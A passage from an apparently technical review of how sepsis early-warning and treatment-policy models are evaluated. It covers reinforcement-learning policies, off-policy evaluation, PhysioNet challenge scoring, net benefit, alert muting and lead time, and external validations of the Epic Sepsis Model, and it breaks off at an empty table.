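If a classifier reads the patient's whole history and gives an accurate probability of sepsis, that probability is the POMDP's belief. In the two-state model, the best policy is then a threshold on the classifier's output. A team could find it by testing several thresholds on past records and keeping the one with the lowest total penalty. A POMDP is more useful when the classifier reads only the last few minutes or hours, because the belief also takes earlier evidence into account. It can also help when one decision affects the next.

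The challenge that Hong and colleagues entered has no such link between decisions. Their agent has two recurrent neural networks, which keep a running summary of earlier readings. The actor network chooses whether to predict sepsis, and the critic network estimates the future score. Training makes a choice more likely if it led to a better score than the critic estimated, and less likely if it led to a worse one. The agent can therefore train directly on the challenge's score, which rewards early predictions and penalises false ones, whereas an ordinary classifier trains only to match the labels.

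However, the challenge scores each hour separately and adds up the results, and a prediction changes neither the patient nor the later scores. Reinforcement learning therefore has no long-term consequences to plan for. The best choice in any hour is the one with the higher expected score for that hour, and an ordinary classifier can make that choice if it estimates how likely sepsis is and when it would begin. The agent's average of −0.15 is also hard to judge without a baseline, because never alerting loses points for every septic patient too, unless the score is rescaled so that never alerting gets zero.

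Planning matters more if the first warning is final. In some reinforcement-learning systems for sepsis, a policy network reads the record as it grows and either waits or commits to a warning, and the user sets how much accuracy to give up for an earlier one. If such a system outperforms others, the gain may come from the part that reads the record rather than the rule for when to warn. AUROC can't separate the two because it doesn't measure when the alert comes. *Alert* (2025), which covers early classification of any time series, keeps the classifier separate from the trigger rule so that researchers can tell which one produced a gain. Comparisons of sepsis systems would be more convincing if they also separated the two.

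When staff time is limited, each alert also affects later ones, since a nurse who answers a false alarm has less time for the next patient. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) simulates a sepsis service with a fixed number of staff slots. When slots were scarce, a system with a fixed threshold would have needed about 67% more nurse capacity to achieve as much as one with the best threshold for the slots available. The best threshold also depended on how staff chose among the alerts. At very low capacity, a lower threshold worked better if staff put the most promising cases first, because their sorting removed the weaker ones. These gains came from fitting the threshold to the staff available, which a hospital can do without a more complicated policy.

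### Choosing the first treatment

Rosenstrom and colleagues use a model without hidden states. Their software reduces more than 40 vital signs and laboratory results to flags (normal, abnormal or not measured) for two kinds of inflammation, seven organ systems and septic shock, and adds the patient's location. Whenever this description changes, the policy is either to wait or to end the decision process by giving fluid or an anti-infective drug, usually an antibiotic. Giving both at once is not an option because the researchers wanted to know which should come first when nurses are short of time. They also cite a related model by Ayvaci and colleagues for deciding when to alert, based on the SIRS score and traits such as age.

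The model searches for the policy with the lowest expected total of penalty points. For each unit of time, it adds 1 point per failing organ system, 9 for septic shock, and from 0 (general ward) to 5 (intensive care) for location. Death adds 2,000 points, and a discharge to another hospital, a care facility or home health care adds 1,000. Giving either treatment adds 200, so in this model ten unnecessary treatments are about as bad as one death.

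The resulting policy treats in almost nine out of ten states, usually with an anti-infective. A condensed version that staff could remember treats anyone who has a failing organ system or septic shock, or who is in intensive care or a step-down unit, and otherwise waits. The researchers applied both versions to 30 random samples of 5,000 visits in which doctors had treated without a long delay.

| | Full policy | Simple rule |
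|---|---|---|
| Change in predicted probability of death | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Change in time to first treatment | −106 minutes | −38 minutes |
| Change in number of failing organ systems at treatment | −0.19 | −0.27 |

The simple rule does at least as well on predicted deaths and organ dysfunction, so the full calculation seems to add little except speed. The gain in speed also varies widely between patients. For the 58% whom both the policy and the hospital treated in the emergency department, the policy would have started treatment only 49 minutes earlier. Much of the average gain comes from another 13%, whom the hospital treated on a general ward and the policy would have treated in the emergency department about 19 hours sooner. For the 11% whom both treated on a general ward, the policy would have started treatment about 15 hours later than the hospital did.

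False alarms hardly show up in this evaluation because patients had to receive at least one dose of an anti-infective or have a positive viral test to enter the study. The policy was never tested on the many hospital patients whom nobody suspected of infection. Many of them would trigger it, since any oxygen above room air counts as respiratory dysfunction and a creatinine above 1.2 mg/dL counts as kidney dysfunction. Treating such patients sooner will always look good in this study group, because doctors treated everyone in it anyway.

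The predicted death rates are also questionable, because the published formula for moving between states uses the average time before each move but not the number of patients who made it. Suppose ten patients recover from a state after ten hours on average, and one dies after one hour. The formula gives death a probability of 91%, although only one patient in eleven died. This may explain why a fall of 0.007, also reported as 2.2%, implies an average risk of death of about 32%, which seems far too high for patients with a median stay of four days.

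### Outcomes that nobody observed

Liu and colleagues and Hong and colleagues could check their predictions against patient records because predictions made years later could not have affected the care or outcomes recorded there. Their results show how accurate the alerts are, but not whether using them would improve patients' outcomes. Even the accuracy is uncertain for patients who were treated early. An antibiotic may stop an infection before the patient meets the definition of sepsis, and an alert for that patient then counts as a false alarm.

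A claim about deaths or recovery requires an estimate of what would have happened under a different decision. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), which uses sepsis as its running example, calls this off-policy evaluation. In a trial, researchers could try the policy on many patients and average the results, but with old records they have to find patients whom doctors happened to treat as the policy would have.

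Tsoukalas and colleagues found favourable outcomes in 49% of cases that matched their policy and 37% of those that didn't. They counted a case as a match if the patient received at least one of the recommended antibiotics, which is a loose test when the policy recommends several. Doctors also choose antibiotics using information that the model's six variables leave out, such as where the infection is, so the patients who matched may have had infections that were easier to treat. The data were also sparse, with only 38 patients ever recorded in the model's sepsis state and 17 in septic shock.

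Evaluating a decision to wait is even harder, because doctors rarely leave an infected patient untreated. Rosenstrom and colleagues found only six visits in which a patient tested positive for a virus and received neither fluid nor an anti-infective, so they substituted 672 visits in which treatment was delayed, mostly by 24 to 72 hours. Of these visits, 232 ended in death or discharge to hospice.

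This group could make waiting look either too dangerous or too safe. The patients were older than the rest and stayed a median of 23 days, so many probably had complicated illnesses that would have gone badly anyway. But doctors may delay treatment in patients who look well, and anyone who died before treatment could not enter the group. The patients were also followed from admission to discharge, so much of the course counted as untreated probably came after treatment had begun.

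Splitting a few hundred patients among thousands of states leaves little evidence about each state. Only about a fifth of the states had ten or more visits. In intensive care, the policy recommends waiting when a patient has septic shock and all seven organ systems are failing, which no doctor would do, because the one patient who reached that state died. The policy also has no recommendation for states that are missing from any of its three groups of records, so in the evaluation it had to wait until the patient reached a state it covered.

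The choice of penalties also casts doubt on these policies. Rosenstrom and colleagues tested 39 sets of penalties and found that the conditions for treating stayed much the same, while the choice between fluid and anti-infectives changed. But they varied only the penalties for treatment and for the final outcome, and kept those for location fixed. Tsoukalas and colleagues asked physicians to set the rewards, which included −60,000 for septic shock and −100,000 for death. Before any discounting, two steps in septic shock are therefore penalized more than death. A policy that is optimal under such rewards may not be what a patient or doctor would want.

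One alternative is to infer the goals from what doctors did. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) compares the actions in successful and failed cases and gives more weight to decisions that seem to have affected the outcome. In its case study of a single sepsis patient, the learned policy responded to abnormal vital signs sooner than two rival methods. It is impossible to tell from that patient's record whether acting sooner would have helped.

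### Few matching patients, and the effect of the time step

When a policy makes many decisions per patient, exact matches become rare, and researchers usually weight the patients instead. For every decision, they divide the probability that the new policy would have taken the recorded action by the probability that doctors would have. They multiply these ratios over the whole stay to get the patient's weight, *w*, and then take a weighted average of the outcomes. The effective sample size shows how many patients really contribute:

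effective sample size = (sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²).

The effective sample size is a hundred when a hundred patients have equal weights, but it is close to one when a single patient has nearly all the weight, however many records the database holds.

A shorter time step gives a policy more chances to disagree with the doctor. Over 80 hours, a policy makes ten decisions with eight-hour steps and 80 with one-hour steps. If it agrees with the doctor 90% of the time at each step, it agrees throughout for 35% of patients with eight-hour steps and 0.02% with one-hour steps.

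In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) measured the effective sample size for policies that choose doses of fluid and vasopressors. They used 18,377 US intensive care stays, with about 2,750 in the test set. The effective sample size was 48 for a policy trained and tested on one-hour steps and 306 for one trained and tested on eight-hour steps. The one-hour policy had an estimated value of 95.8, on a scale where 100 means that everyone survives and the doctors' own decisions score 94.1. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 93.5 to 97.9, so it may be no better than the doctors. Another policy scored 96.9 with an effective sample size of 2.2. Sun and Tang found that estimates tended towards 100 as the effective sample shrank, which is unsurprising when 94% of all patients survived.

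Longer steps leave more patients with usable records but obscure the order of events. Most sepsis treatment studies have used four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure falls at 13:10 and a nurse starts fluids at 13:30 in the same step, the software may treat the fluids as a response to the previous step's readings and the fall in pressure as happening after the fluids were given. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found this reversal in more than 70% of cases where a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it were in the same step.

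They then trained agents on data from simulated diabetes patients and tested them on the simulator, which showed their true results. Every agent trained on four-hour steps did worse than the decisions in its own training data. The usual evaluation from past records did not reveal this, and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. Diabetes control is a different task from sepsis alerting, but any evaluation that groups events into the same steps as the training data could have this fault. Sun and Tang's evaluation also grouped events into steps. Their best overall results came from steps of one or two hours, though the ranking changed with the training method, and the estimates for short steps were based on the fewest patients.

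### Tests on live patients

All the sepsis results above come from stored records or simulations, which is normal for policies learned this way. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of reinforcement learning from past data, published between 2016 and 2026. Only three had tested their policies in a prospective human trial. Two others used a simulated environment, and the remaining 45 relied entirely on historical data. A hospital could start with a silent run on live records, like the Alabama pilot, to measure how many alerts a policy produces across all patients, including those not suspected of infection, before it influences anyone's care.

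## Scoring a stream of alerts

An early-warning system that checks a patient every hour for three days makes 72 decisions, most of them not to alert. To compare two systems, researchers have to reduce thousands of hospital stays like this to a few numbers. They must decide how much each kind of mistake matters, as in the decision models, and whether to count hours, alerts or patients. These choices can make the same software look excellent or almost useless.

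### The PhysioNet score, hour by hour

The 2019 challenge run by PhysioNet, an online archive of medical data, and the Computing in Cardiology conference put a price on every hour. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*, asked teams to write algorithms that read intensive care records and decide, for each hour of each stay, whether to predict sepsis. The points for each decision depend on how far that hour is from onset:

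| Hour | Points for predicting sepsis | Points for silence |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before onset | −0.05 | 0 |
| 12 hours before | 0 | 0 |
| 9 hours before | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 hours before | 1 | 0 |
| 3 hours before | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Onset | 0.33 | −1.33 |
| 3 hours after | 0 | −2 |
| Any hour, patient never septic | −0.05 | 0 |

The values change linearly between these points. The reward for predicting sepsis rises to 1 at six hours before onset, then falls to zero at three hours after onset. Not predicting sepsis carries no penalty until six hours before onset, after which the penalty grows every hour. Nothing is scored beyond three hours after onset.

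If a patient's sepsis begins at hour 48 and an algorithm predicts it from hour 45 onwards, the algorithm loses 0.67 points for not predicting it at hours 43 and 44, then gains 2.33 for hours 45 to 51, for a total of 1.67. The best possible total for this patient is 7.5, and an algorithm that never predicts sepsis would get −10, so 1.67 is two-thirds of the way from the −10 to the 7.5. The official score applies the same conversion to the total for all patients, so an algorithm that never predicts sepsis gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

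If the algorithm predicts sepsis in 20 hours of a 60-hour stay by a patient who never becomes septic, it loses 20 × 0.05 = 1 point, which cancels the gain from one perfectly timed hour in a septic patient. Predicting sepsis in a septic patient also avoids the penalty for missing it, so the scoring favors alerting more than this comparison suggests. At the onset hour, predicting sepsis scores 1.67 points more than not predicting it, which equals the penalty for about 33 false-alarm hours. Over the whole episode, the difference is 17.5 points, or 350 false-alarm hours.

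The single-decision formula gives very low thresholds with these scores. An algorithm that knew an hour was either six hours before onset or in a non-septic patient should predict sepsis whenever the probability exceeded 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%. At the onset hour, the threshold falls to 2.9%. *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees with Optimal Sample Weighting* (Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry, 2019) shows the consequences for the entry that came sixth. At the threshold with the highest utility, 45.1% of non-septic patients triggered at least one alarm. Among the septic patients the entry detected, the median first alarm came 27 hours before onset, when a prediction loses points.

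Hammoud and colleagues attribute early false predictions to the heavy weight the score gives to hours near onset. They proved that an ordinary classifier can maximise the score if each training hour is weighted by the difference between its scores with and without an alert. The onset hour then weighs 33 times as much as an hour on the previous day. Training therefore favours a slightly higher risk estimate at onset, even if it leads to many early false predictions. Of 407 septic patients with long enough records, 283 had a higher risk score 15 hours before onset than at onset, so raising the threshold did little to make the first alarm more timely.

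The score also assumes that the algorithm repeats its prediction every hour. If it predicted sepsis once, at the perfect moment, and then stopped alerting, it would gain 1 point but lose 10 for the later hours, because the formula ignores the earlier warning. Its total of −9 would be barely better than the −10 for never alerting. In a hospital, one well-timed message that a nurse acts on might be all the patient needs. The PhysioNet score is therefore a poor guide to any system that mutes repeat alerts.

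The score also depends on which time counts as onset. The challenge uses the earlier of the SOFA rise and the first sign of suspected infection. The invented road-accident patient's SOFA score rose at 13:00, and the doctor suspected infection at 17:00. An algorithm that predicts sepsis from 15:00 onwards gets −6.1 points for this patient. If onset were the time of suspicion, the same predictions would get +0.3.

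### Leading entries at the hidden hospital

The organisers published records of 40,336 patients from two US hospital systems, A and B, and kept all records from a third, C, hidden. Teams could train on A and B only. The final test used unseen patients from all three, and Reyna and colleagues reported these scores for the five leading teams:

| Place | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | All three |
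|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.345 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 | 0.339 |
| 4 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 | 0.337 |
| 5 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 | 0.337 |

At hospital C, all five systems scored lower than software that never predicts sepsis. The combined score doesn't show this because most of it comes from patients at the hospitals whose data the teams had used for training.

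An algorithm's AUROC would have been a poor guide to its utility at hospital C. Reyna and colleagues (2020) compared all the entries in the challenge and found that those with a high AUROC at hospital A also tended to have a high one at C (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). For utility, the correlation between the two hospitals was −0.03. Within hospital C, AUROC and utility were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05).

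One likely reason is that each team tuned its alert threshold on A and B. If an algorithm's risk scores are all a little higher at C, it still ranks the patients in the same order, so its AUROC doesn't change, but many more non-septic hours cross the threshold. Retuning the threshold on local patients would fix this. It would not help if the variables mean something different at C, for example because doctors there order tests for other reasons. The challenge results aren't enough to distinguish these two explanations.

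### Net benefit, and who sets the price

The organisers judged that 20 false-alarm hours should offset one perfect hour. Reyna and colleagues chose the values to reflect "the broad clinical realities" of sepsis care, and they invite hospitals to substitute their own. They cite observational studies that link delay to deaths, but they did not calculate the penalties from them. The single penalty of 0.05 has to cover alarm fatigue, unnecessary antibiotics and wasted attention, although the harm of a false alarm depends on what the alert prompts staff to do.

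Net benefit deals with this by leaving the price open. It counts the true alarms and subtracts the false ones at a chosen rate:

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × *t*/(1 − *t*)) / number of patients.

Here *t* is the threshold probability, the lowest risk of sepsis at which someone would want an alert. It plays the same part as the threshold in the single-decision formula, so a *t* of 10% means that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and each false alarm cancels a ninth of a true one. For the detector with 40 true and 95 false alarms in 1,000 stays, of which 50 involve sepsis, the net benefit per 1,000 stays is:

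| Threshold probability | False alarms that cancel one true alarm | Detector | Alert on everyone | Never alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 38.1 | 30.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 29.4 | −55.6 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.7 | −357 | 0 |

The 29.4 in the middle row means the detector is worth as much as one that finds about 29 septic patients and raises no false alarms. In the last row, it is slightly worse than having no detector. A detector has a positive net benefit only if its PPV is higher than the threshold probability, and this one's PPV is just under 30%.

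A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, moving the model's alert threshold to match each one. Cost curves, from computer science, also show performance over a range of relative weights for false alarms and missed cases, and Millard (2025) shows that decision curves correspond closely to one type of cost curve. Readers can then look up performance at the weighting they think is right. Someone still has to choose that weighting, and a clinician who would accept nine false alarms per true one is stating a preference that may rest on very little knowledge of how false alarms and missed cases affect patients.

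According to *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, the Pediatric Sepsis Data Challenge takes one prediction per child at admission and ranks models by sensitivity at a fixed maximum false-positive rate.

Unlike the PhysioNet score, net benefit gives full credit for any true alarm, whether it came six hours or six minutes before onset, unless the researchers build timing into their definition of a true alarm. Net benefit also depends on what they count as one alarm.

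### Hours, alerts and patients

Suppose a system has a 2% chance of a false alarm in each hour of a non-septic patient's stay. Its specificity is 98% per hour, which sounds very good. If the hours were independent, the share of non-septic patients with at least one false alarm in 72 hours would be

1 − 0.98⁷² = 77%.

A patient's successive readings are correlated, so real false alarms cluster in the same people and reach fewer patients than they would if each hour were independent. If each patient's status changed only every six hours, 22% of patients would have at least one false alarm. If the same patients triggered the alarm in every hour of their stay, 2% would. All three cases average 1.44 false-alarm hours per patient, and the PhysioNet score treats them as equal. On a ward they are very different, because muting can remove most of the repeat alarms when the same patients trigger them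 every hour, but almost none when the hours are independent.

Sepsis is also rarer per hour than per stay. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) puts the frequency of physiological deterioration, a broader category than sepsis, at 0.02 per patient-day. At that rate, about 0.5% of hours fall within the six hours before an event. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the detector whose PPV was 30% across 1,000 stays would have a PPV of about 4% across all patient-hours. The AUROC, or C-statistic, does not reflect this drop, yet *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes it as still the primary metric for these systems.

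Counting every prediction can also make a system look better than it is. A system might alert eight times on each of ten septic patients and once on each of 120 patients without sepsis. Of its 200 alerts, 80 are correct, a PPV of 40%, but only 10 of the 130 patients it flags, or 8%, have sepsis. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2021) criticises simple counts because they give every correct prediction the same value, although the eighth alert about one event adds little to the first and may do harm by interrupting someone who is already treating the patient.

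*Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* shows how much a model's results can change when it is run hourly. Its ward model had an AUROC of 0.862 when scored at one chosen moment per stay. The researchers then ran the model every hour on 17,441 past stays, skipping hours when a patient was already on antibiotics or off the ward, and counted only the first alert in each stay. It alerted on 3,532 patients, including 388 of the 557 who became septic, for a sensitivity of 69.7% and a PPV of 11.0%. Only 245 patients, or 6.9% of those it alerted on, became septic within 48 hours of the alert. For the other 143 of those 388, the first alert came more than two days before onset and seems unlikely to have detected the same illness.

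### One model scored two ways

Four methods of scoring are common, and papers often give a result without making clear which one produced it.

| Method | What it uses from a septic stay | What it uses from a non-septic stay |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-level | One result for the stay, usually whether an alert came before onset | One result for the stay |
| Peak-score (the usual form of patient-level scoring) | The highest score before onset | The highest score in the stay |
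| Prediction-level, or continuous | Every score; those within a set time before onset should be high | Every score; all should be low |
| Fixed-horizon | The score at one set time before onset, such as six hours | The score at one comparable time |

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied two of these methods to the same patients. The researchers studied version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with the widely used Epic patient-record software and scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. They counted a score of 25 or more as an alert. The model ran silently in three Boston-area hospitals from August to October 2024, and the data cover 31,951 emergency and inpatient stays, of which 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis.

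The patient-level result used each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score in the whole stay. The prediction-level result was based on whether the highest score in the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight, checked every hour starting two hours after admission. It was the average of the AUROCs calculated separately for each hour since admission.

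| | Patient-level | Prediction-level | Prediction-level, muted for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% | Not reported |
| False alarms per true alarm | 6 | 24 | Not reported |

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, net benefit is positive at a PPV of 14.5% and negative at 4%. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because a false alarm is a wrongly flagged patient in the first and a wrong hourly prediction in the second. A patient without sepsis whose score stays above 25 all afternoon adds one false alarm to the first count and several to the second, though a nurse might see only one message.

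Much of the gap in AUROC comes from which patients the two methods compare. Non-septic stays lasted a median of 4.7 hours, so most were probably short emergency visits by people at little risk, while septic stays lasted a median of 6.8 days. The patient-level method compares a septic patient in the worst eight hours with all of those short-stay patients. It also ignores any false alarms that a septic patient triggered before that window. The prediction-level method compares patients who are still in hospital at the same hour. After the first 12 hours, these are mostly sicker patients, and few develop sepsis, since 72% of cases began within 12 hours of admission. That makes the task harder and the hourly estimates less stable. Other hospitals have reported prediction-level AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for the same model, so 0.62 may be unusually low.

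The scores also depend on the onset rule. Tuttle and colleagues required a culture order, an antibiotic order and a two-point rise in qSOFA. An infected patient whose kidneys fail without a change in breathing, mental state or blood pressure is not septic by this rule, so an alert on that patient counts as a false alarm. Epic's developers trained the model on the same definition, which should favour the model. Under a full SOFA definition, the PPV might be higher and the AUROC lower.

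### What muting does to the measure

The AUROC of 0.53 with muting is partly a result of how the alerts are scored, so it does not by itself show that the model is worthless in practice, even though hospitals commonly mute repeated alerts. Suppose a patient triggers an alert at 10:00 and meets the definition of sepsis at 18:30. The alert counts as false because sepsis began eight and a half hours later, outside the eight-hour window. If muted hours count as hours without an alert, the seven hourly predictions from 11:00 to 17:00 also count as misses, because they all fall within eight hours of onset.

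Tuttle and colleagues give a similar explanation. Patients who later become septic often trigger an early false alarm, which then mutes the alerts closer to onset. Muting lost nothing if the nurse responded to the 10:00 alarm by checking the patient every hour, but if the nurse examined the patient, found nothing and moved on, it suppressed a 15:00 alert that could have been valuable. No AUROC can distinguish these two cases.

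Counting alerts gives a more direct measure. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, the Berlin intensive care study, muted each patient for four hours after an alert, with the threshold set for 80% sensitivity before muting:

| Alerts per patient-hour | No muting | Muted for 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| US data, septic | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| US data, not septic | 0.25 | 0.06 |
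| Berlin, septic | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Berlin, not septic | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Muting removed about three-quarters of the alerts in every group, but in Berlin that still left more than three a day for each patient without sepsis. Septic patients triggered about 1.3 times as many alerts per hour as the others both before and after muting, so muting barely changed the chance that a given alert was wrong.

### When peak scoring flatters a model and when it doesn't

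The Berlin researchers also used three methods to score their US-trained model, a neural network that predicts sepsis in the next six hours. With continuous scoring, the AUROC was 0.84 on the US data and 0.67 in the eight Berlin units, where 10.3% of admissions were septic. Peak scoring in Berlin gave about the same result as continuous scoring, whereas Tuttle and colleagues had found a gap of 0.24 between the two methods. Scoring at a fixed horizon of six hours gave an AUROC of 0.61.

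The difference between the two studies comes largely from how long each patient has to produce a high score. A patient's peak score can only rise as the software takes more readings. If the chance of a false alarm were an independent 2% each hour, 10% of non-septic patients would trigger one in a five-hour visit and 38% in a day. In Boston, most non-septic patients went home within hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm. In Berlin, septic patients' records stopped at onset, while non-septic patients' records ran until discharge or for seven days. The non-septic patients therefore tended to have longer records, which brought their peak scores closer to those of the septic patients. They were also critically ill, which made them harder to tell apart from septic patients than people on a short emergency visit.

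The Berlin researchers tested this explanation by matching each non-septic patient with a randomly chosen septic one. They gave the non-septic patient a pretend onset at the same number of hours after admission and discarded the rest of the record.

| Scoring method | Change in AUROC after matching, US data | Change in AUROC after matching, Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | −0.06 | Little change |
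| Peak score | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Fixed horizon, 6 hours | −0.14 | Little change |

Peak scoring improved in both places once the records were of similar length, as expected from the explanation. The fixed-horizon result fell by 0.14 in the US data for a different reason. Without matching, researchers usually score a non-septic patient a few hours before discharge, when the patient is well enough to leave and easily recognised as low-risk. Matching replaces that easy hour with one from earlier in the stay.

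The scoring method can change which model scores higher. In Berlin, the neural network scored higher than a simple logistic regression in every comparison except the fixed horizon without matching, where it scored lower. Anyone choosing between two products on published AUROCs should first check that both were calculated with the same method.

The Berlin researchers prefer continuous scoring without matching, because software on a ward also runs until the patient leaves. That seems right for estimating how many alerts staff will receive. From its PPV, a nurse who receives an alert can judge how likely the patient is to become septic in the next six hours. A patient-level figure is better for estimating how many septic patients the system would miss altogether. A fixed-horizon figure is harder to use for either purpose, because staff at the bedside don't know when onset is six hours away.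 In the researchers' decision curves, which used continuous scoring, the model had a modest net benefit at low threshold probabilities in the US data and a limited one in Berlin.

### Alerts too late to help

All these methods tend to give better results when the alert is closer to onset. In the US data, the AUROC at a fixed horizon reached 0.92 one hour before onset. By then the signs of sepsis are plain, and staff have the least time to act on the warning.

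*Early Warning Systems* (2019), an article in the *Journal of Hospital Medicine*, applies this criticism to PPV. If half of a system's alerts are correct, its PPV is 50% whether the correct alerts came before a clinician could first have recognised sepsis, at that moment, or hours later. Only alerts that come before that moment can give clinicians new information. The PhysioNet score accounts for timing better by reducing the reward as onset approaches, although it still gives a third of a point for a prediction made at onset.

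Useful lead time is the lead time minus the time staff take to respond. Tuttle and colleagues found that the Epic model alerted on 650 of the 1,049 septic patients before onset, with a median lead time of two hours. For a quarter of the 650, it was 45 minutes or less. If a hospital needs two hours to see the patient, draw cultures and give the first antibiotic, only about half of the 650 alerts would come early enough for treatment to start before onset, and the sensitivity for useful alerts would fall from 62% to about 31%. With a response time of 45 minutes, it would be about 46%. A hospital could therefore gain as much from a faster response as from a better model.

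These figures may still be too generous, because they measure lead time to the onset of sepsis, and treatment can begin earlier. Under Tuttle and colleagues' rule, a patient is septic only once the record shows orders for cultures and antibiotics and a rise in qSOFA. If a doctor orders both at 17:00, the software alerts at 20:00 and a drop in blood pressure raises the patient's qSOFA at 21:00, the study counts an hour of lead time, although the alert came three hours after the orders. Measuring the time from the alert to the first antibiotic order would identify such cases.

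### Patients treated before they meet the definition

Early treatment creates the opposite error, because an alert counts as false if antibiotics stop the infection before the patient meets the definition of sepsis. Hospitals that are better at treating infection early will have more of these false alarms in their records.

The ward study gives some idea of how many alerts this could affect. Within 48 hours of the first alert, 6.9% of patients became septic, 13.2% received antibiotics or similar drugs, and 23.9% had cultures taken. In total, 29.1% had some sepsis-related treatment, test or outcome, including death or a move to intensive care. The share of alerts worth attention probably lies between 6.9% and 29.1%. The upper figure is too high because doctors take many cultures from patients who turn out to have no infection, and patients go to intensive care for many other reasons.

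The ward researchers excluded patients who were already receiving treatment. This removes alerts from which doctors would learn nothing new, but it doesn't help with patients who start treatment after the alert, and it narrows the study considerably. After this and their other exclusions, the researchers kept 70,034 of 401,235 hospital stays.

Once clinicians can see the alerts, their responses can change the labels used to score those alerts. An alert may lead to antibiotics that prevent sepsis, and the record will then show a false alarm. It may also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose kidneys are failing for some other reason. Those orders count as suspected infection, so the patient meets the Sepsis-3 criteria and the alert looks correct. A silent run avoids both problems, so it is a better way to measure accuracy. Accuracy figures collected after a system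 goes live can be too high or too low, and the records alone aren't enough to tell which.

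## How many cases deployed systems miss and how many alarms are false

Most independent evidence on deployed sepsis alerts concerns the Epic Sepsis Model. The first version missed most cases at the hospitals that checked it, and many of its alerts came after doctors had already acted. The second version, which each health system trains on its own records, is clearly better. But when hospitals set it to catch 60% of septic patients, it still flags roughly three to seven patients without sepsis for each patient who has it.

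### The first Epic model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It calculates each patient's risk score from a formula with the same weights at every hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays (7%). At a threshold of 6, the model alerted on 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of them involved sepsis, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis, or 67%.

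Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the difference to the definition of sepsis. Singh explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which is less useful than predicting sepsis they would otherwise miss. The Michigan team instead combined the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with diagnosis codes backed by SIRS criteria and organ dysfunction.

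Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, that ward doctors and nurses need a higher one, and that each health system has to choose its own balance. But Michigan's operations committee had chosen 6 from Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%, and it would not have changed the model's AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

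Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These are the septic patients whom the model flagged and who did not get timely antibiotics. Alerts could have helped these patients most, but there was only one such patient for every 38 alerts. The other 660 septic patients whom the model flagged got timely antibiotics anyway.

Results were no more encouraging at a county health system in Houston, which switched on the first version in December 2022. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to the system's two emergency departments in 2023. It used Sepsis-3, with onset at the SOFA rise, and the alert threshold was again 6. The model alerted on 2,253 of the 5,433 septic patients at some point in their stay, a sensitivity of 41.5%, with a PPV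 of 31.4%.

Those figures look better than Michigan's, but half of the 2,253 alerts came after onset, and the median lead time was zero. If only the alerts before onset are counted, sensitivity drops to about 21% and the PPV to about 16%. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, the reported sensitivity was 14.7% and the PPV was 7.6%. That sensitivity excludes septic patients whose alert came at some other time, and including them would lower it to about 10%. Some of the delay may not be due to the model, because the pop-up appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart.

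### Accuracy before clinicians act

An alert can count as early even when it follows the doctor's first orders for tests or treatment. To test for this, Kamran and colleagues took 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and discarded every score that came after the first order for a blood culture, lactate test, antibiotic or intravenous fluid. They then recalculated the first Epic model's accuracy from each patient's highest remaining score.

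| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
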